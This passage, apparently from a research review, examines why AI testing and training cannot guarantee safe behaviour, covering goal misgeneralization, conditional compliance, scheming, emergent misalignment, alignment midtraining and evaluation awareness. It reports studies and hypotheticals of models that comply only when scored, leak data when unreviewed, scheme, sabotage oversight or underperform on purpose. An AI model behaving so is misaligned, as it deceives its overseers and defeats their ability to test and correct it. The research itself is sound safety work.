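A million kinds of failure need not alarm developers if the failures are minor and together affect only one conversation in 100,000. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore more useful to them than a count, but it too depends on how they sort the failures. If they treat an invented court case and an invented medical study as two kinds instead of one, they will have more kinds that occurred only once, which raises the estimate. It can range from zero, if they treat all failures as one kind, to the observed failure rate, if they treat every failure as its own kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds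 for Language Models* (2026) notes that sorting its data by form kept paraphrases apart and made the unseen share look larger. When Pal and colleagues divided movements more finely, about 95% of the distribution fell in states with fewer than five recordings, but that figure partly reflects how finely they divided the states, as well as how people move.

Neither estimate measures severity. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same unnecessary question. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted all of a user's data. Each would count as one kind. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each state by how bad its consequences are, but developers would have to guess the weights for kinds that nobody has seen.

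Both estimates also stop being valid when the distribution shifts. The 0.4% applies to the next conversation only if it comes from the same distribution as the first 10,000, and the minimum of 160 includes only kinds that can occur under that distribution. If the developers give the chatbot access to users' bank accounts, it may fail in ways that were impossible before, and they could not estimate the number of these ways from the old record.

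### States nobody has imagined

Good–Turing can cover failures that nobody imagined beforehand, because the developers only have to recognise them afterwards. Planning is harder because the developers have to choose before seeing the failures. In standard decision theory, a person choosing between acts lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability, and picks the act with the best average result. Each state specifies everything the person is uncertain about. Bayes' rule removes the states that new information rules out and scales up the probabilities of the others, but it cannot add a state to the list or raise a probability from zero.

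Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, developed a theory of how a person's beliefs should change when the list grows. They build the states from acts and consequences, so that a state specifies which consequence each act would have. Suppose the maker of a cleaning robot has to choose between a strong and a mild cleaning fluid, and each could leave the floor either clean or dirty. That makes four states:

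| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fluid | clean | clean | dirty | dirty |
| Mild fluid | clean | dirty | clean | dirty |

If the maker learns that a fluid can also poison an office dog, each of the two acts has three possible consequences, which makes nine states. If the maker instead thinks of a third act, such as cleaning with steam, each of the three acts has two possible consequences. This makes eight states, because each of the original four states splits in two. With ten consequences and 50 acts, there would be 10⁵⁰ states.

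A person can also discover a connection between an act and a consequence that were both already on the list. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but it did not occur to them that the bowls could help spread it.

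Karni and Vierø prove that, if the person's choices meet certain conditions, the ratios between the probabilities of the old states stay the same when the list grows. Suppose the robot's maker gave the four original states 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. After learning about the dog, the maker gives the five new states 20% in total. The original four then drop to 32%, 24%, 16% and 8%, still in the ratio 4:3:2:1. Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism because probability moves from old states to new ones, whereas in Bayesian updating it moves from excluded states to those that remain.

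The theory does not determine the 20%. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory does not determine a person's initial probabilities either, and that in both cases one can infer them from the person's choices. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the robot's maker before the discovery, when the dog is not in the model. The fixed ratios are also questionable, because someone who learns that there are dogs in the office may conclude that the floors will be dirtier than expected, which makes the states with dirty floors more likely relative to the others.

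In a later paper, Karni and Vierø (2016) consider people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine. Such a person sets aside some probability for unknown consequences and gives them a value, good or bad. Both numbers describe how the person chooses, and the theory includes no test of their accuracy. A developer with a record of past use could use the Good–Turing estimate for the probability, as long as the distribution stays the same. The developer would still have to guess the value, which matters more than the probability for a rare catastrophe.

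### Whether one scenario carries the risk

Writers on AI risk often describe particular scenarios, such as a single system seizing power or a war that AI makes worse. CeSIA claims that no single scenario accounts for most of the probability, so preventing the best-known one would leave most of the risk. For example, if there were twenty independent scenarios, each with a probability of 2%, the probability of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Preventing one of them would reduce this to 32%, and getting below 5% would require preventing eighteen.

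A list like this is easy to pad. If someone splits one of the twenty scenarios into ten variants and gives each variant 2%, the total rises from 33% to 44%, though nothing in the world has changed. The ten variants should share the original 2%. People do not reliably do this, and Karni and Vierø discuss a model by Ahn and Ergin (2010) in which the probabilities of an event's parts can add up to more than that of the whole event. The total also depends heavily on the individual figures, and few people can tell by judgment whether an unprecedented event has a probability of 2% or 0.2%. If each of the twenty scenarios has a probability of 0.2%, the total is only 4%.

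The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If twenty scenarios each have a 2% probability, the chance that at least one happens could be anything from 2%, if they always happen together, to 40%, if no two can happen together. Suppose they all require the same fault, such as training that leaves a system with goals its developers did not intend. If the fault has a 10% chance of existing, and each scenario then has an independent 20% chance of following, each scenario's probability is still 2%. But the chance of at least one is about 10%, compared with 33% if the scenarios were fully independent. Preventing a single scenario would barely lower that chance, whereas fixing the fault would prevent all twenty.

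The claim that risk is spread over many scenarios therefore doesn't by itself show that developers need many remedies, but it is a reason not to rely on preventing the scenarios one at a time. CeSIA says that OpenAI has fixed the glitch token described above but not its underlying causes, so similar failures remain possible. But CeSIA also doubts that AI safety has a single solution, and war and deliberate misuse can cause a catastrophe even if every system does exactly what its users want.

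Surveys give some idea of how researchers divide the risk. In August 2020, an online survey went to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that drives humanity extinct or permanently ruins its future, and to say how likely it was that each of several scenarios had been responsible. The survey described five:

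- a single hostile system quickly takes over the world;
- many systems that accidentally learned to seek influence end human control;
- systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about;
- AI makes a war between humans worse;
- people misuse AI on purpose.

The median answer for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. Most of the other scenarios respondents described had no public write-up.

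Individual answers were much less even than these medians, so the medians don't show that respondents agreed the risk is spread evenly. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios. If respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different answer, the averages would still have been even, but answers would have differed from the mean by 28 percentage points on average. The actual figure was between 9 and 18, depending on the scenario, so opinion was less polarised than that. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

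The survey also somewhat supports the objection about shared causes. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the first three scenarios, all of which involve systems that pursue goals people did not intend. Better control over those goals could make all three less likely. The answers predate ChatGPT. They are also conditional on a catastrophe, so they do not show how likely respondents thought one was.

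Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey of AI researchers' concerns. Existential risk was not among the ten most common, and only 3% named it as their greatest worry. The researchers named a wide range of more immediate social problems.

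## Why the same training record fits many different behaviours

Developers with a complete list of situations would still need to know what a system does in each one to predict its behaviour, and its training record covers only the situations in which they scored it.

Suppose a system can meet only 20 situations and has two possible actions in each, one right and one wrong. The developers score it in 15 of them and train it until it makes no mistakes in those 15. Either action in each of the other five is consistent with this record, so 2⁵, or 32, different policies fit it. Only one of them is right in all 20 situations.

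The general argument is as follows.

1. During training, a program scores what the system does in certain situations and adjusts the system's values to improve the score.
2. If two policies act alike in all of those situations, they get the same score, however differently they act elsewhere.
3. The scores therefore give no reason for training to end with one of these policies rather than the other.
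4. Something else must decide, such as the structure of the network, its starting values or the method of adjusting them.

These other factors give a learning method its inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some policies rather than others that fit the data equally well. Baum and colleagues conclude that inductive bias alone determines what happens outside the scored situations. Each training adjustment still changes behaviour in unscored situations, often for the better, because a neural network uses the same values in every situation. Without these side effects, a trained network could not handle new inputs. But the scores don't measure them, and a different network or training method might have produced different side effects from the same data.

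### The coin and the right-hand wall

The CoinRun agent that ran past the moved coin is a simple example. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that researchers designed the game to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A program generates as many levels as they need, and the levels vary widely in difficulty. But if the coin is always at the right-hand end, "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same score, however many levels the agent plays.

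In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues investigated what the agent had learned instead of seeking the coin. When they let it walk through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going right in all 114 trials, so it was not aiming for the wall. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic had therefore learned a different wrong rule from the one that guided the agent's movement, although both were learned from the same levels.

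The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Randomising the coin's position in only 2% of levels made the agents pursue it far more reliably in tests, and higher percentages helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a similar result, in which an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the right-hand fifth of the level could then find it anywhere.

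Variety does not always work so quickly. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse had to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze. They then placed the cheese at random within a larger and larger area around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large, even though heading for the corner no longer always worked. Training can therefore leave an agent with a rule that some of its training examples contradict.

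The researchers also ran an experiment in which neither answer was clearly wrong. They trained an agent to go to a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from inductive bias.

Later researchers have looked for remedies that need no further rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. This difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A second agent, which used a method called ACE, continued learning in the test levels without any reward information, and the paper reports that it generalised to the correct goal. Even without rewards, those levels provide evidence that the coin is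 not always at the right-hand end. But developers can use this method only if they have examples of the new situations, and they have none for the kinds they did not foresee.

### Rules with an expiry date

Arvan (2025), a philosopher at the University of Tampa, draws a far more sweeping conclusion in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American. He argues that no research can establish whether a model will misbehave until it is too late. He compares two rules a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Until that date, every observation fits both rules. The date has since passed without an AI taking power, but the argument works equally well with a later one. Arvan adds that looking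 inside the model does not help, because this too gives researchers only a limited set of observations.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same logical point in the 1950s with an invented colour. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every emerald examined is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit both the prediction that emeralds first examined later will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

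This is the general doubt about induction that Yudkowsky sets aside, and it would rule out every inference from experience. Arvan recommends controlling AI as societies control people, through police, military and social practices that encourage good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. The same doubt applies to his proposal, because the historical record of deterrence is also consistent with deterrence working until now and failing later.

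Philosophers disagree about what justifies people in expecting green emeralds rather than grue ones. Goodman pointed out that whether green is the simpler idea depends on the language. In English, only grue has a date in its definition. But suppose "bleen" applies to blue objects before that date and green ones after it. Someone who grew up with the words grue and bleen would need a date to define green. Goodman's own answer was that people should rely on terms with a long record of use in past predictions. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) proposes a solution based partly on the complexity of a model's assumptions.

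A trained network's structure and training method make some rules easier to learn than others, whichever language people use to describe them. To follow a rule with an expiry date, the network must keep track of the date and act on it, which does not improve its training score. This makes such a rule less likely to arise by accident, but not impossible. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers deliberately trained conditional rules into language models, and further safety training did not remove them. Arvan's argument shows that observations never logically exclude a hidden exception, but it gives no reason to expect any particular one.

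### Compliance that depends on being scored

Baum and colleagues describe an exception that is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on an arbitrary date. They call an occasion "scored" if what the system does on it changes the system's values, counts in a test or affects its release. They compare a policy that always follows the developers' norms to one that follows them only when it estimates that it is likely to be scored. Their example is an email agent that must never disclose private messages. The conditional version forwards none while someone reviews its traffic, but forwards some to rescue a stalled negotiation once the review stops.

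In CoinRun, researchers could tell the two rules apart by moving the coin and scoring the result. The developers can't run the equivalent experiment here, because they would have to score the agent on an unscored occasion. Both policies comply whenever the developers score the agent.

Hidden tests do not solve this problem. Developers can make a test look like ordinary use, but they still score it, and a policy can depend on any remaining difference between scored and unscored occasions. The same applies to records of real use once developers train on them. Baum and colleagues therefore hold that more varied data can fix a failure like CoinRun's but not this one, because developers cannot collect the data that would separate the two policies.

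This logical point becomes a safety problem under two assumptions. The first is that some use goes unscored, which is almost inevitable for agents that people buy to work unsupervised. The second is that the system can distinguish scored from unscored use better than chance. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which the best language model, given one transcript of a test and one of real use, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time.

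The second assumption suggests a partial solution. Suppose developers record every use and afterwards choose one in a thousand by lottery for scoring. A policy can respond only to what is in the situation, and nothing there indicates whether the lottery will pick it, so the system will, on average, break the norms at the same rate in scored and unscored uses. The scored uses are then a random sample, and the rule of three applies to them. This works only if the developers have a complete record and can recognise violations. They may have no record if a customer keeps its data private or the agent uses a channel that nobody monitors. Baum and colleagues have similar doubts about learning from incidents in real use, which mainly reveal harms that are large enough to notice and that someone traces back to the system.

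Baum and colleagues also argue that repeated repairs favour conditional compliance. Developers release a system, find some of its failures and train those away, but the failures they missed remain. Baum and colleagues compare this with a sieve that lets only small balls through. If the small balls happen to be green, the sieve delivers green balls, but it selects them for their size. Similarly, repeated training may deliver a system that complies, but it selects for escaping detection.

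Some developers, including Anthropic, give their models written norms. Baum and colleagues argue that a model may still learn only which actions score well, and not the norms themselves, because the way it turns a text into actions is part of its policy, which scoring shapes. A policy that treats the text as binding and one that follows it only when doing so scores well will act alike whenever anyone scores them.

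*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a related result and gives an example. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary training methods to make a small language model that complied when its input explicitly signalled a test and behaved differently when the input only implied one. This shows that such a policy is possible, but not how often one arises unintentionally. Santos-Grueiro also stresses that tests remain informative about the range of situations they cover.

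Baum and colleagues leave open which policy training produces. A bias towards simple policies would favour unconditional compliance, because the system would not need to estimate whether it is being scored. Conditional compliance would be favoured if training tends to reuse existing abilities, since language models learn to adapt to context before alignment training begins. The paper claims only that a system's behaviour when scored cannot prove that it complies on all other occasions.

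### Whether bad policies are likelier because there are more of them

Some writers have tried to predict what training will produce by counting the possibilities. In the example with 20 situations, 31 of the 32 policies with a perfect record go wrong somewhere, so one might put the chance of a faulty system at 31 in 32. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises an argument of this form by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about schemers, which are systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. According to this argument, a system that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high scores, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training would serve them all. There are thus "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal, one should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith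 finds a weaker version more convincing, in which the many ways to end up with a schemer mean only that the possibility deserves substantial weight.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary machine learning. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits, and only a tiny fraction of them get even half of the remaining pairs right. By this count, the network should fail on new pairs, but in practice such networks do learn to add.

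A network can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on new data. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new data, even though many of the bad networks had parameter values quite similar to those it found.

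Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord (a straight line between two points on a circle) is longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two end points at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle. Similarly, we can't say how likely a trained system is to have a particular policy until we specify how training picks one.

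One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay defends counting by applying it to programs instead of functions. Suppose every program is 100 bits long and a certain rule takes up 40 of them. The other 60 bits can have any value, so 2⁶⁰ programs follow the rule. A rule that takes up 50 bits has only 2⁵⁰ programs, about a thousand times fewer. More programs therefore follow simpler rules, which is consistent with networks learning to add. The commenter regards counting and simplicity as two descriptions of the same thing. The commenter also argues that the simplest goals would still be badly misaligned, and that training would not remove them from a system capable of scheming, because the system would give the right answers in training whatever its goal.

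This answers the addition example, but the argument must now show how easily a real network would learn bad goals, not just that there are many of them. Nobody can yet calculate that for a large language model. Belrose and Pope think the existing evidence on inductive bias counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer in a test. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, a figure based on judgment rather than measurement. However, a new system prompt was enough to change the behaviour of the misaligned GPT-4.1.

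Belrose and Pope's addition example is also limited, because the new sums resembled the training examples and a schemer would do well on similar data too. They cite research in which performance in training predicted performance on fairly different data, but those were tests of ability, which a schemer would have no need to fail.

Belrose and Pope also discuss an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots eat equally well wherever the dots are mostly flies, so natural selection cannot favour either. Belrose and Pope see no problem in this, because evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter. That may be good enough for a frog that stays in its pond, but an AI system in situations unlike its training is more like a frog in a place where many of the black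 dots are not flies.

In the same discussion, one commenter cited CoinRun as evidence against the counting argument. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough to teach agents to seek it, even though a vast number of policies fit that training record and most of them don't seek the coin in general. But when the coin was never moved, the same training method produced agents that followed the wrong rule, so the experiment is not evidence that inductive bias reliably favours what developers want. The commenter who defended the counting argument added that CoinRun agents are far too simple to scheme, so they can't settle the argument about schemers.

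In a discussion below the 2026 post, another defender of counting accepts that there is no single correct way to measure the space of possible goals, but argues that almost any reasonable way gives friendly goals only a tiny share of it. The post's author replies that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a minute fraction would produce one with legs, yet evolution has readily produced legs. A selection process can reliably arrive at something that is rare among the possibilities. The author claims only that nobody knows how hard it is to design training that reliably arrives at friendly goals. The author grants that counting provides some evidence, but gives it less weight the further the count is from the way developers train these systems.

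## How far alignment training carries over to new situations

Researchers can't tell which policy training will produce by counting the possible ones, so they train a model in one range of situations and measure its behaviour in another. Good behaviour sometimes carries over to quite different situations, but in some experiments, training that looked narrow or harmless made a model behave worse in situations unrelated to that training.

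### How different the test is from the training data

An experiment like this needs evidence that the test situations differ from those in training. To check this, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested whether a classifier could distinguish training prompts from test prompts using a numerical representation of each prompt's content. Developers can similarly compare test inputs with records of real use.

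The researchers report the result as an AUC, the probability that the program gives a random test prompt a higher score than a random training prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For three public collections of harmful requests, the AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998. When the researchers split the training data in half and had the program try to tell the halves apart, the AUC was 0.503.

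A high AUC shows that two sets of prompts differ, but they may differ only in something irrelevant to safety, such as phrasing. In this study, AUC was a poor predictor of failure. After standard training, two of the three models gave the fewest harmful responses to AdvBench, the collection easiest to distinguish from the training data, while the third gave the most.

The three models had 8 to 9 billion adjustable values each, and other developers had removed their safety training. They gave harmful responses to between 73% and 94% of the test requests. Kumar and colleagues then trained them on about 7,400 prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe response. The standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the safe response more likely relative to the unsafe one. It reduced harmful responses to 23.5% on average. The researchers' method uses the same data in three stages, from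 easy examples to hard ones, and reduced them to 9.9%. An example counts as easy if the model's answer before this training is already closer to the safe response than to the unsafe one.

Kumar and colleagues also sorted the prompts by type of harm. The types that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. For these thinly covered types, harmful responses fell from 29.7% with standard DPO to 7.5% with the staged method. For the other types, they fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. The researchers emphasise that the drop in percentage points was larger for the thinly covered types, but the rate fell by about three-quarters in both groups. Prompts of the thinly covered types were about 1.8 times as likely as the others to get a harmful response with standard DPO, and still about 1.7 times as likely with the staged method.

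The difference between the methods barely showed in the scores on familiar data. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, preferred the safe response in 89.2% of held-out examples from the training distribution when trained with an older staged method, and in 88.8% when trained with the new one. On the three outside collections, its harmful response rate averaged 34% with the older method and 13% with the new one. A developer who chose by the scores on familiar data would have picked the older method, which did much worse on the outside collections.

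This is good evidence that training can carry over to kinds of situation that are rare in the data. It is weaker evidence about unforeseen kinds, because the types of harm came from AI companies' published policies and the right response was nearly always to refuse.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small dataset of 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had security flaws. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

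Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice about the same subjects did not become misaligned. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for wrong answers instead of training it on example answers, although a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer.

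The effect was surprising because someone who read the 6,000 pieces of insecure code would expect a model trained on them to write insecure code, and would have no obvious reason to ask it about bank robbery.

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often recognise what a feature responds to. From 2.1 million features, the researchers picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then raised and lowered the activity of these features while the model answered questions, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

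The strongest of the ten features responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters, including malicious ones, from the text in its initial training. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens whatever makes such code more likely, including the imitation of a malicious character, which also behaves badly in other situations. In the terms of the previous section, "write insecure code" and "act like a malicious character" both fit the data, and the model's inductive bias favoured the second more than people had expected. The experiments with raised and lowered features show that these features influence misalignment. It is less certain how training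 strengthened them, and Wang and colleagues call their account plausible rather than proven.

The same mechanism also seems to spread good behaviour. Training the insecure-code model on correct health advice for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced its misalignment to 0.5%, but it still wrote insecure code more often than a model retrained on secure code. A repair can also fail to carry over to other contexts. The misaligned GPT-4.1, for example, showed the problem again after its repair when given a system prompt about coding.

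These experiments used artificial data, often in large amounts. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once about a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was bad. In a more realistic experiment, they rewarded a model for cheating on real coding tasks. The model scored zero on their main misalignment test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

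Fine-tuning can cause misaligned behaviour even when every training example is appropriate. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models fine-tuned only on answers that were appropriate in their own context. When these models were tested in a different context, where the same behaviour was wrong, the share of misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. A hypothetical model that has learned to share a patient's details with the patient's doctor might also share them with an employer, and a developer who checked every training example would find nothing wrong.

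The side effects of fine-tuning can make a model safer or riskier. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 213 fine-tuned models with the two models they came from. The fine-tuned models were riskier on average in many categories of behaviour, but safer on copyright. The size and direction of the change varied so much between models that the average is little help in predicting how any one of them changed.

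### Training on documents about AI conduct

If a model picks up broad characters from text, developers might be able to supply a better one. Several groups have tried this by adding documents about how AI systems behave to the text a model learns from before alignment training. Three studies from 2026 tested how far the effect of these documents extends.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, about 1% of the training text was artificial articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. The researchers then gave the models short scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned. The model trained without the added documents chose the misaligned option in 45% of cases, and the model trained with them did so in 9%. On a second set of questions, for which the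 researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

Documents about badly behaved AI had a weaker effect. They raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the first set and left it unchanged on the second.

The benefit of the good documents survived further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. After that training, with a system prompt that called for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the second set of questions was fairly similar to the first, since both used the same two-option format and the same AI model wrote both from texts about AI safety. The documents also did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

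OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used tests that were less like the training material. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good conduct. They trained a second copy on the same number about bad conduct, and gave a third copy none. All three then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

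On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study. The good-conduct and bad-conduct copies scored about the same on five of seven tests of chat behaviour, and on one of the other two, the copy that had read about bad conduct behaved better. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as writing code for impossible tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

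In the chat tests, the model behaved at least as well with either kind of document as with none. OpenAI suggests that the documents' subject matter may have helped more than how the AIs in the stories behaved.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a setting to remove the influence of the models' earlier training data. In it, a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a fictional charter, which shares out work by rules that don't mention price, or by hiring the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later required a crew that wasn't the cheapest, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained instead on documents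 about profit-seeking dispatchers, then fine-tuned in the same way, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Next, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) with ones where the two crews differed and the right answer was the cheapest. The charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so every example that could distinguish between them favoured profit. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the levels was also enough to change what most agents pursued. A few examples can determine what a system pursues when the rest of the data leaves it open. This helps developers if they choose those examples on purpose and harms them if the examples get in by accident.

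Talking to the model would not have revealed the change, because the model with the 164 examples discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as the one without them.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning, which demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model followed the other two 19% of the time without the charter documents and 53% with them. For a smaller model, the figures were 26% and 37%. In a second setting, with an invented programming language, models used the undemonstrated rules less and less as fine-tuning on the others continued. The researchers ran most conditions only once, and they copied public methods, which they expect are worse than those AI companies have.

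All three studies found that training on documents can change a model's behaviour when the test resembles the documents or when later training does not determine the behaviour. Their results differ on how well the effect lasts, and their designs differ in too many ways to show exactly why. Tice and colleagues used small models, simple tests and no reinforcement learning (training by reward), while OpenAI used a larger model, more realistic tests and a great deal of reinforcement learning.

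When Baines and colleagues replaced example answers with rewards in the final stage, the difference the charter documents made shrank from 34 percentage points to 8, so reinforcement learning probably weakens the effect. The kind of test must also matter, because OpenAI's three copies still differed on the original questions after the same reinforcement learning that preceded the other tests.

### Covert actions and evaluation awareness

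A more direct approach is to train against the unwanted behaviour itself. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. Their method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to recall written principles and reason about them before it acts. Across 26 tests outside the training distribution, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%.

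OpenAI later used some of the same tests in its study of documents and found that stories about well-behaved AI made no consistent difference. The models were different, but the comparison suggests that training on the behaviour itself carries over more widely than training on descriptions of it.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the fall in covert actions hard to interpret. Suppose a model takes covert actions in 20% of the situations it treats as real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 35% of the tests, the measured rate is 13%. If training then makes it recognise 98% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.4%, even though its behaviour in real use does not change. Such a large jump in recognition would be surprising, but a smaller one could explain part of the improvement, and the researchers could not rule this out.

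OpenAI raises the same possibility about documents on AI conduct. A model trained on thousands of stories about AI systems under observation may simply have become better at detecting when it is being observed.

To test how a model handles a rare and serious choice far from its training data, researchers usually have to invent the situation. The stranger the situation, the more easily the model may recognise it as a test. Good behaviour in such a test may then be weaker evidence than it looks of how the model would behave in a real case. One remedy is to start from real conversations. OpenAI did this in one of its chat tests, which replaced the last reply in conversations with ChatGPT.

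### Broadening the training set

When alignment training carries over poorly, the obvious response is to train on more varied situations. Developers can add new decisions, such as whether an agent should accept being shut down, to teach the model what to do in cases its earlier training did not cover. They can also present familiar decisions in new settings, for example in longer conversations or with different tools, to teach it which details to ignore.

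How much a broader training set helps depends on how the new situation differs from it. For example, a model that has learned to refuse dangerous medical requests in English conversations of up to 100 messages might be used on a different subject, in another language, in a conversation of a thousand messages, or with access to a pharmacy's ordering system. A conversation of 50 messages is within the range of lengths the model has seen, even if no training conversation had exactly that length, but one of a thousand messages is far outside it. Training on more medical subjects does not widen that range. A single measure such as the AUC combines all these differences, so two test sets can be equally far from the training data and still pose quite different problems.

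Each of the experiments above changed the situation in only one or two ways. Kumar and colleagues mostly changed the type of harm, and Tice and colleagues mostly changed the source of the questions. Success with one kind of change is weak evidence of success with another. For example, after the staged training, Kumar and colleagues' Yi-1.5-9B model gave harmful responses to fewer than 3% of the requests in the three outside collections. In a separate test, the researchers forced it to begin its answer with the opening words of a harmful one, and it produced a harmful response 15.3% of the time.

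*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* lists four ways agents differ from chatbots: an agent receives long and messy inputs, can take many more actions, responds to the results of its earlier actions, and relies on software that guides its planning and memory. Most alignment training compares short text answers given to short prompts. The paper cites a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard alignment training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. It also cites Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that, as agents, models often carried out harmful requests that they usually refused as chatbots.

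Training models as agents should help, but customers can connect a model to software its developer has never seen. This training is also more expensive, and complex behaviour is harder to score than a short answer.

There is also no general rule for how much variety is enough. The mouse in the maze needed far more of it than the CoinRun agents did. Adding situations can introduce conflicts like the 164 assignments that overrode the charter. Because behaviour that is right in one context can spread to another where it is wrong, developers need examples that show where it should stop, but they can write these only for contexts they have thought of.

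### Predicting carry-over before training

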